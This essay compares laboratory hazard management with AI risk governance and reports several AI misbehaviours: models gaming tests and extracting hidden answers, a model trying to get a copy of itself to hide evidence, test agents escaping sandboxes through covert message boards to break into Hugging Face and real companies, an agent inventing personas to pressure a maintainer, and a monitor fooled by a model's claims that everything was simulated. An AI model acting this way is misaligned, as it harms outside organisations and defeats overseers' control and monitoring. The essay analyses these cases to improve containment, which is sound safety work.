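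*Removing some of a material lowers the hazard.* A laboratory holding 45 grams of plutonium-239 and no other radioactive material can move 10 grams elsewhere and drop below Category 3. Deleting one copy of a model doesn't affect the other copies. A developer that is certain it holds every copy can remove the hazard by deleting them all. After a theft or an open-weight release it can't be certain, and deleting its copies would only deprive it of its own model.

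Two of the department's practices carry over because they don't depend on these conditions. Grading a facility as if its safeguards had failed corresponds to testing a model with its refusals and filters switched off. Grading a facility by its largest stock corresponds to testing a model with the best tools and instructions anyone is likely to give it. The purpose in both cases is to learn what the hazard could do before deciding how much protection it needs.

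### Computing power as a substitute for weight

Developers cannot weigh a model's weights as a laboratory weighs a hazardous material, but they can count the computation used to train the model. They measure it in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to developers of models that used more than 10²⁶, ten times as many.

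A compute threshold has some of the advantages of a weight limit. A developer must plan and pay for a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use before it starts. A large run is hard to hide because the chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. A compute threshold can also serve as a quick initial screen that needs no detailed analysis, like the one the department uses.

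A count of training operations cannot give a hazard grade, because nobody can calculate from 10²⁵ operations how many computer networks the resulting model could break into, the way one can calculate a dose of 1 rem from 1,090 grams of plutonium. The relation between computing and ability also changes over time. As training methods improve, a developer can get the same ability from less computing. It can train a small model on the answers of a large one, or improve a finished model by giving it better tools, and little of this shows in the original count. The department has updated its plutonium thresholds too, but it did so because scientists learned more about doses, not because plutonium had become more dangerous.

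European law is suitably cautious about its computing-power threshold. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below it as posing such risk. Used this way, computing power determines which models to examine, and the hazard grade depends on the examination.

### Capability thresholds and the trouble with measuring them

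Developers' own policies rely mainly on capability thresholds. In principle, capability is a better basis for a threshold than computing power, since the harm comes from what the model does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Applying such a threshold requires measuring the ability, and two attempts in 2026 showed how hard that had become.

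METR (2026) published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

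The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The interval's upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

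Repeated plutonium spills give scattered results, but everyone agrees on what airborne dust is, whereas METR's three figures differ by a factor of more than twenty because it is unclear what should count as doing the task. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring useful work, but it is not obviously right for judging danger. A model that can find and extract hidden code has shown a skill that matters to anyone worried about break-ins.

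METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well be right, but it shows how much an outside tester can depend on the company it is testing. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

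A good result might not be reassuring either, because a model, unlike plutonium on a scale, may behave differently when it is being tested. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and, in an incident OpenAI reported, tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

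OpenAI had similar difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on 7 August the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached its Critical level. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). For the 25 days in between, OpenAI did not know the model's grade, whereas the manager of a plutonium store would have known the material's category from the delivery note.

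OpenAI acted before it was certain. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. Acting before certainty is the sensible rule when measurement fails, and any federal hazard scale for AI would need it. But a developer that treats every doubtful model as Critical will slow a great deal of harmless work, and more of the strongest models will be doubtful as tests become less able to measure them.

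### Biology as the middle case

Nuclear material is very unlike model weights. Pathogens are closer because they multiply. A researcher who takes a few bacteria from a dish leaves plenty behind, and those few can soon become billions, so a safety officer learns little by weighing them. The American rules on dangerous organisms and toxins, known as the select agent regulations, therefore treat toxins and live organisms differently. A researcher may hold up to one milligram of botulinum toxin without coming under the regulations, because the toxin can't reproduce and a limit on its amount is meaningful. The regulations have no such exemption for the live bacteria that make the toxin.

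Information about a pathogen can also be hazardous. Scientists published the last parts of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and a team led by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the sequence to rebuild the virus. After that, securing stored samples could not contain the hazard, because a laboratory with the right skills and equipment could make the virus again from the published sequence. Nobody can recall a sequence once it is public, and the same is true of model weights.

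Yet biologists can grade hazards into biosafety levels without measuring quantity, because organisms fall into kinds whose traits are stable. Lassa virus infects people in much the same way from year to year, so an expert committee can study it once, list it and recommend a level to every laboratory in the country. Viruses do mutate, and researchers sometimes alter them on purpose, but then the laboratory reviews that particular experiment.

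Each frontier model resembles a new organism, so its developer can't look up its hazard grade. The grade may also change after the first assessment, when users connect the model to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. A list of models by name would need revising every few weeks. Biologists' practice of reviewing particular experiments suits AI best, along with their caution when data are lacking.

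### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic took the biological model more literally than any other developer. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set out the AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-1 covered systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous ability but were not yet much use to a criminal. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined because no such model existed.

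The borrowed scale soon proved hard to apply, because a developer can't always tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. The decision followed the biologists' advice on missing data, and OpenAI reasoned in much the same way about Astra a year later.

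Version 3.0 of the policy, a thorough rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main parts are now Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of Anthropic's models. The levels no longer organise the policy as they once did. The rewrite also dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic explained that preset levels had proved more ambiguous than it expected.

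AI developers also use named thresholds, but it is harder to tell whether a model has crossed one. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking to do harm, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both judgments can be true, but a reader could not predict the second from the first. By contrast, someone who knows that a store holds 45 grams of plutonium-239 can predict its category from that alone.

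### Is biology a helpful comparison?

Some writers on catastrophic risk think the comparison with biology misleads more than it helps. Pathogens attack human bodies, which have natural defences and which medicine has studied for centuries. An AI system might do harm through computer networks, electricity supplies, financial markets or public opinion, few of which have thoroughly tested defences. Biology also has settled rules for handling dangerous organisms, and health agencies collect reports of disease. AI had nothing comparable when these writers first made the argument.

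A model could cause many kinds of harm, which is a good reason not to copy the precautions of a biosafety level. Choosing gloves, respirators and inward airflow depends on knowing how an organism enters the body. The range of harms is a weaker reason to reject grading altogether, because a developer can grade one ability at a time. OpenAI rates cybersecurity separately from biology, so a model can be at a high level in one and a low level in the other.

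The institutions that AI lacked have begun to appear. California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. This system is new and much less extensive than disease reporting, but a gap that new laws can close does not show that the two fields are inherently different.

Biosafety levels grew out of decades of experience, including records of which organisms had infected laboratory workers and how, so the people who wrote them knew which precautions had failed. AI developers wrote their levels before most of the accidents that could inform them, so a label such as ASL-3 can suggest a tested match between danger and safeguard that nobody has established. Defenders of the levels can fairly reply that waiting for the accidents would be worse. This justifies provisional levels, but not the confidence that the borrowed name may inspire.

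AI developers may learn most from biology where biological containment has failed. Nobody can recall a published DNA sequence, so many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous organism. This places the control where information becomes a physical thing. For a stolen model, the equivalent point is the large collection of chips needed to run it, and companies that rent out such chips could check their customers. This check would be harder than the one for DNA, because a company cannot tell from a file of weights what the model can do. It would also miss any model small enough to run on a computer the thief already owns.

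## Who is harmed, where and when: accidents at the bench compared with released models

Companies that check who is ordering DNA or renting chips are protecting strangers. Most laboratory safety rules protect the people in the room, which is a reason to doubt that they suit a company whose product reaches the public. The argument from locality runs like this:

1. Laboratory accidents usually do their harm near the work.
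2. The harm usually comes soon after the mistake.
3. The people doing the work usually bear it.
4. So rules that protect workers protect nearly everyone, and the person taking a risk has a reason to care.
5. A released AI model harms strangers, possibly months later, and how much harm it does depends on its users.
6. So laboratory rules would leave most of the people at risk from AI unprotected.

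The Texas Tech explosion fits the first four steps. It injured a student as he stirred the 10 grams of compound he had helped decide to make.

### How local laboratory harm is

Records from biology mostly support the claim that harm stays near the work. Between 2004 and 2010, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received 639 reports of releases in American laboratories, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Only 11 involved an infection, and nobody died or passed an infection on. These figures depend on laboratories reporting their own mistakes. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reviews earlier lists of such events and finds that none is complete.

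Carcinogens, a main concern of the Laboratory Standard, can cause cancer decades after exposure. The standard, OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, therefore requires employers to act long before anyone falls ill. An employer with reason to believe that workers' exposure to certain regulated substances routinely exceeds a set level must measure that exposure and tell the workers the result within 15 working days.

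The claim about motive is the weakest. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents in which laboratory workers caught infections. Most of those infected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. Experienced people may do more of the dangerous work, but knowing the danger and being its most likely victims did not keep them safe. At Texas Tech, the student took off his goggles, and the professors who never wrote down the 100-milligram limit were not the ones doing the grinding. Laboratories have rules and inspections because self-preservation is unreliable, so the lack of that motive among an AI developer's staff matters less than the argument suggests.

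### Strangers, delay and users

A model offered online works wherever its customers are. If an attacker uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's appointment software, the patients who lose their appointments may live on another continent and may never have used the model. The attacker may wait months before using the flaw, and the hospital may never learn that a model helped.

The Laboratory Standard protects employees, whom it defines as people employed in a laboratory workplace who may be exposed to hazardous chemicals there. The employer can name these people, so it can train them, equip them, measure their exposure and send them to a doctor. A developer cannot do any of this for the hospital's patients.

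A developer can monitor how customers use a released model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and keeps customers' data from that model for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this policy has real drawbacks for customers. Monitoring for misuse resembles measuring the air in a laboratory, since both can reveal danger before anyone is hurt. But if misuse comes to light after two months, the data that recorded it may already have been deleted.

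The developer's staff also have less personal reason to be careful than laboratory workers, whose own mistakes can injure them. An engineer who approves a weak filter runs no more risk from it than anyone else, though she may care a great deal about strangers and her company may fear lawsuits.

Some laboratory controls, such as goggles, exposure limits and medical examinations, protect only people exposed to the work, so they are no use against harm from a released model. Written limits, new reviews when work changes, near-miss records and stop-work rules can also protect people outside the laboratory, but only if whoever sets the limits considers harm to outsiders.

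### Where the law says a laboratory ends

The Laboratory Standard also shows where American regulators think laboratory work stops. It applies only to "laboratory use" of hazardous chemicals, which must meet four conditions:

- The work is on a laboratory scale, meaning that the containers are ones that can be "easily and safely manipulated by one person".
- The workers use several chemicals or several procedures.
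- The procedures are "not part of a production process, nor in any way simulate a production process".
- Protective practices and equipment are available and in common use.

OSHA's laboratory standard does not regulate software, but its reasoning applies to AI developers. One person can deal with a small chemical spill, and laboratory procedures keep changing, but neither is true of a factory that makes the same product by the tonne. Other OSHA standards cover chemical use that falls outside the definition of laboratory use, so the manufacturer has to follow different rules.

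A company serving a model to millions of customers is plainly no longer doing laboratory work, because its service is a production process and no single person could handle what goes wrong. A team testing one copy of a new model on an isolated computer is still doing something like laboratory work. The boundary lies between these cases, because the definition also excludes work that simulates production. A factory that tries out a process in a pilot plant is outside the definition even if it sells nothing. By the same reasoning, a trial with a few thousand customers, or a model that a whole company uses every day, is no longer a laboratory experiment.

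The final training run of a commercial model is harder to classify as laboratory work or production. It is an experiment, because nobody knows what the model will be able to do, but the company also intends to sell the result. The standard excludes workplaces "whose function is to produce commercial quantities of materials", and a single set of weights can supply all of a company's customers. A sensible developer would apply both laboratory and production rules to such a run.

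### Three kinds of release

Once a model leaves the laboratory, the developer's remaining power over it depends on how it released the model.

| Kind of release | What the developer can still do | Nearest laboratory practice |
|---|---|---|
| Online service | Add filters, suspend customers, change or withdraw the model | Letting visitors use equipment that stays in the building |
| Access for vetted users | The same, for a known list of users | Sending a dangerous organism only to a registered laboratory |
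| Open weights | Publish a better model and hope that people switch | Publishing the recipe |

Anthropic's June release combined the first two kinds. The company offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, after officials learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

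The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and at 9:59 p.m. it received an error message. Anthropic had taken less than five hours to withdraw a model available to hundreds of millions of people. No manufacturer can recall a physical product so quickly or so completely. Withdrawal only stops new use, though, and customers still knew about any flaws they had already found with Fable 5.

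The withdrawal was also much broader than the order. The government objected to foreign users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it cut off everyone. Mythos 5 came back sooner for some users because Anthropic knew who they were. The government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, while the public waited until 1 July for Fable 5. A developer that has checked its recipients beforehand can withdraw a model from only some of them.

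Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot cut off users or shut down every copy, which limits recall as a control. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. One of them, Kimi K2.7, came from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was no worse than others, but an order to one company still cannot withdraw an ability that a published model already has.

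The developer of an open-weight model also has to build the safeguards into the model, since anyone who downloads it can run it without the company's filters. Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, measured how often instructions hidden in a document or web page could take over a model within 15 attempts. The rate was 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3 per cent for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon, according to iAfrica's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. This comparison cannot show that publishing weights makes a model weaker, because these models differ in much besides openness, and two closed models did badly on another Gray Swan test, which measured cheating to get a good score. It does show that someone who downloads a model may get one that is easy to hijack, and the developer cannot repair that copy afterwards.

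### Live anthrax from Dugway

Laboratories also send hazards to people elsewhere. On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that it had found live anthrax spores in a shipment from the US Army. The spores, a dormant form of the bacterium that can survive for years, should have been dead. They came from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which irradiated anthrax to kill it and supplied the killed spores to laboratories developing defences against biological weapons.

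The US Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) says that Dugway prepared 86 batches between 2004 and 2015 and issued a "death certificate" for each after tests found no survivors. When staff retested the 33 batches still in stock by a new method, 17 contained live spores. Samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted 575 shipments. Nobody could retest the other 53 batches because the military had none left in stock. US Forces Korea reports that recipients were told to destroy what remained of them.

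This laboratory accident could have harmed people hundreds of miles away, up to ten years after Dugway irradiated the spores, and Dugway's staff had no more reason to fear it than anyone else.

The Army concluded that the shipments posed no risk to public health. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Army report*, Major General Paul Ostrowski, who led the investigation, said this was mostly because the workers who handled the spores had used proper protective equipment. Ordinary safety practices in the receiving laboratories had made up for the sender's mistake. A released model rarely has this second layer of protection, because most of its users are not in a laboratory.

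In National Geographic (2016), the biologist Richard Ebright argued that the Army should have treated the affair as a criminal matter and that every shipment had provided a "seed stock". A recipient with bad intentions could have grown more spores from the live ones while everyone else believed the sample was dead, and protective equipment would not have prevented that. The Army's reassurance covers accidents among careful recipients. Ebright was objecting to the risk of misuse, which is the greater worry with a model that anybody can use.

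Inspections had not uncovered the problem. They took place only every two or three years, laboratories prepared for them, and inspectors checked written procedures and cleanliness but not how Dugway produced its dead spores. A customer found the live spores. Amazon's researchers likewise found the jailbreak in another company's model, so developers need an easy way for outsiders to report problems. Anthropic has since opened a programme for submitting possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. As late as 2016, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* found that no one knew how often attempts to kill a pathogen had failed, because laboratories did not have to identify such failures in their incident reports.

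### How dead is dead enough?

A model with its dangerous abilities blocked is rather like an irradiated spore. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and its safety depends on its safeguards working. Before the release, government and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. But testers can try only some of the possible prompts, just as Dugway could test only part of each batch of spores. The Army's investigators noted that the only way to be certain a batch was dead was to test all of it, which would use it up.

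Both organisations then complained about a standard that nobody could meet. The rules required a laboratory to register if it held even one live anthrax spore, and the Army's investigators recommended exempting amounts too small to infect anyone. Anthropic said that if one narrow jailbreak justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", companies could release hardly any new models. It proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it.

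Each organisation stood to gain from a more forgiving rule, but the argument is sound where the supplier can correct a mistake. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Dugway could not kill spores that were already in 194 laboratories, and a developer cannot add a filter to weights that other people have downloaded. Some tolerance for small failures therefore makes sense for an online service, but open weights warrant much less.

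### Infections that spread and results that teach

An infected worker can also carry a pathogen out of the building. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that counted 309 laboratory infections and escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. It lists six escapes of the SARS virus, one each in Singapore and Taiwan and four from a single laboratory in China. In Beijing in 2004, a student who had caught SARS at a virology institute infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the virus to others.

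Public health workers stopped that outbreak by finding and isolating people who had been in contact with the infected, which works when a disease spreads between people who can remember meeting. There is no comparable list of contacts for a stolen model or a jailbreak posted online. Prompt reporting to the authorities does carry over. The select agent regulations, published in the government's online code of federal rules (eCFR), require a laboratory to notify the CDC or the Department of Agriculture immediately when it discovers that a listed organism has escaped.

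Sometimes the dangerous product of research is the published paper. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details, then changed its mind after reviewing revised papers, and both studies appeared in 2012. This put governments in an awkward position, because no one had asked whether the public should see the results until the experiments were finished.

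The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, moves the question earlier. It bans federal funding for experiments that make organisms more dangerous in listed ways. Researchers whose work might come close must weigh "informational" risks along with biological ones, and they must write a plan for preventing dangerous results before they receive funding. The plan's safeguards can include restricting what information is shared and warning journal publishers before submitting a paper. Critics in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the funding restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Whatever the ban's merits, planning this early suits AI, because a developer that decides before training whether it would ever publish the weights can still build the model differently,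 for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

### Do these rules fit AI better than bench safety?

Laboratory rules offer a parallel to vetted access. Under the select agent regulations, a laboratory may normally send a listed organism only to a recipient registered to hold it, and only after the CDC or the Department of Agriculture has authorised the transfer. The authorisation lapses after 30 days, and the recipient must confirm receipt within two business days. For amounts of toxin too small to need registration, the sender must check and document that the recipient has a legitimate use. A developer does something similar when it vets a customer, and the toxin rule shows that regulators sometimes trust the supplier to do the checking.

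The rules for organisms also require that recipients be able to handle the hazard safely, and AI developers could adopt a similar requirement. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes that users show biosafety certification before getting managed access to models with high-risk biological abilities. The proposal is aimed at hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that lack the training to work safely. A check on motives would miss them because they mean no harm. Certification would work where the user has to handle real organisms to do damage. Hacking would need a different test, because biosafety training is irrelevant to whether someone should have a model that breaks into computers.

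The publication rules are the closest match for releasing open weights, and they are weak. Under the July policy, journals "should consider" setting up special reviews and editors "could consider" applying them. The government enforces the policy by threatening to withdraw research funding and bar violators from federal life sciences funds for up to five years. Institutions that take no federal money are only encouraged to comply. AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so the threat would have little effect on them. The policy also does not restrict purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Outside those cases, someone may use a model to design a dangerous organism, and the restrictions begin only when they propose to make it.

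An online service fits neither set of rules well, since the customer never receives the hazard. Its controls are more like those of a drug company, which watches for harmful effects after a medicine goes on sale and withdraws it if necessary. But the rules for organisms, papers and medicines all apply only when someone decides to release something, so they would not have applied to the test agents that reached other companies' computers in 2026, before any release.

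## Harm during training and testing, and systems that act on their own

AI models can do harm before release, just as a new compound can injure a chemist on the day she makes it. In 2026, agents under test broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each published an account of what their agents had done. Rules that take effect at release are therefore not enough, though many people assume that an unreleased model can do no harm while it stays on its developer's machines.

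### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, back to May, when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Much of this training took place in sandboxes that were supposed to keep the agents from reaching the internet or one another. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied the sandboxes with software. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet through the same service. An internal team noticed signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled the next security incident did not know about the agents' message board on that service.

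That incident began on 4 July, when heavy traffic from the agents knocked the service out. Security staff closed one route, rebuilt the service and accidentally erased the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. The agents looked for answers elsewhere. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

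*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the unsanctioned exchange between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. This was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer, although agents had read online that the scorer also checked the method.

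Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to the agents, and the company admitted its role two days later. As with the 30-gram batch at Texas Tech, the early warning had never reached the people who could have acted on it.

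### Open connections at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

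- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
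- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and notified the organisations four days later. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. In August its staff found a fourth break-in, from January, in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic reported in September that a wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious. A letter to the company, published by the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in Anthropic's replies suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

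AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to find out what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

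| Tests run by | Internet connection | How the problem came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed, but agents got through | Hugging Face caught the intrusion, then OpenAI's own alert sounded | 8 days from the agents' entry to OpenAI's alert |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | A search of old records after OpenAI's announcement | About 3 months for the April case, 7 for the January one |
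| AISI | Open on purpose | AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic | 3 days |

An explosion brings people running, but Anthropic's records held the evidence of a break-in for seven months before anybody looked.

### Was the hazard there before release?

OpenAI's case shows that AI can cause harm before release, because the company never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. AISI's case is less clear-cut, because Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected partners in June and GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. But the unsanctioned actions resulted from the test, not from anything a customer did.

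A single copy of a model can be more dangerous during testing than after release, because the developer does not yet know what the model can do, has switched off its filters to find out, and has told it to attack something. When OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Release still matters because many more people can then use the model.

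The laboratory analogy is only partly restored, because the people affected were strangers, as in the Dugway anthrax shipments. But the harm arose during the work and from poor isolation, as it does in a laboratory, so controls on the work could have prevented it.

### Laboratory remedies

The causes resemble those of laboratory accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved, much as Texas Tech's students carried a precaution over from small batches to a large one. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted security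 staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

All three organisations then improved containment, as a laboratory would. OpenAI is redesigning its networks so that breaking one service does not open a route to the internet, and AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run while it tried its safeguards on smaller ones, much as a chemist returns to working with milligrams.

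Before outside testers could start again, Anthropic asked them to accept conditions that read like a laboratory's checklist:

- Check before every test that the sandbox has no outside connection except to the model itself.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
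- Monitor the run as it happens and end it if the model goes outside the limits.

OpenAI wrote clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

In September a research model got past the new containment, using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of the sandboxes. The agents reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that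 training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

The explosives programme that included Texas Tech did not restart until outside experts had audited its procedures, whereas OpenAI decided for itself that it was ready. On 22 October METR and Redwood published a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

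Outside review of Anthropic has also had limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. For the four break-ins, Anthropic has since agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. Neither arrangement required outside approval before restarting.

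### A hazard that acts

Some laboratory controls assume that a contained hazard, such as vapour in a fume hood, won't look for another way out. That assumption fails for OpenAI's agents, which tried one route after another when they couldn't solve a task.

Laboratories use several barriers because one is likely to hold when another fails. If each of three barriers fails once in a hundred accidents, and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million. With an agent the failures are related, because the skill and persistence that get it past the first barrier also help it past the others. In the worst case, an agent that passes one barrier passes all three, and the chance of all three failing is one in a hundred. OpenAI's agents also told one another what they had found, so one agent's success weakened the barriers around the rest.

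A monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it watches. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which uses a Claude model, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent. Extra layers are still worth having. By Anthropic's account, the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it disclosed in July. But because layers can fail for the same reason, multiplying their failure rates gives an unreliable estimate of the combined risk.

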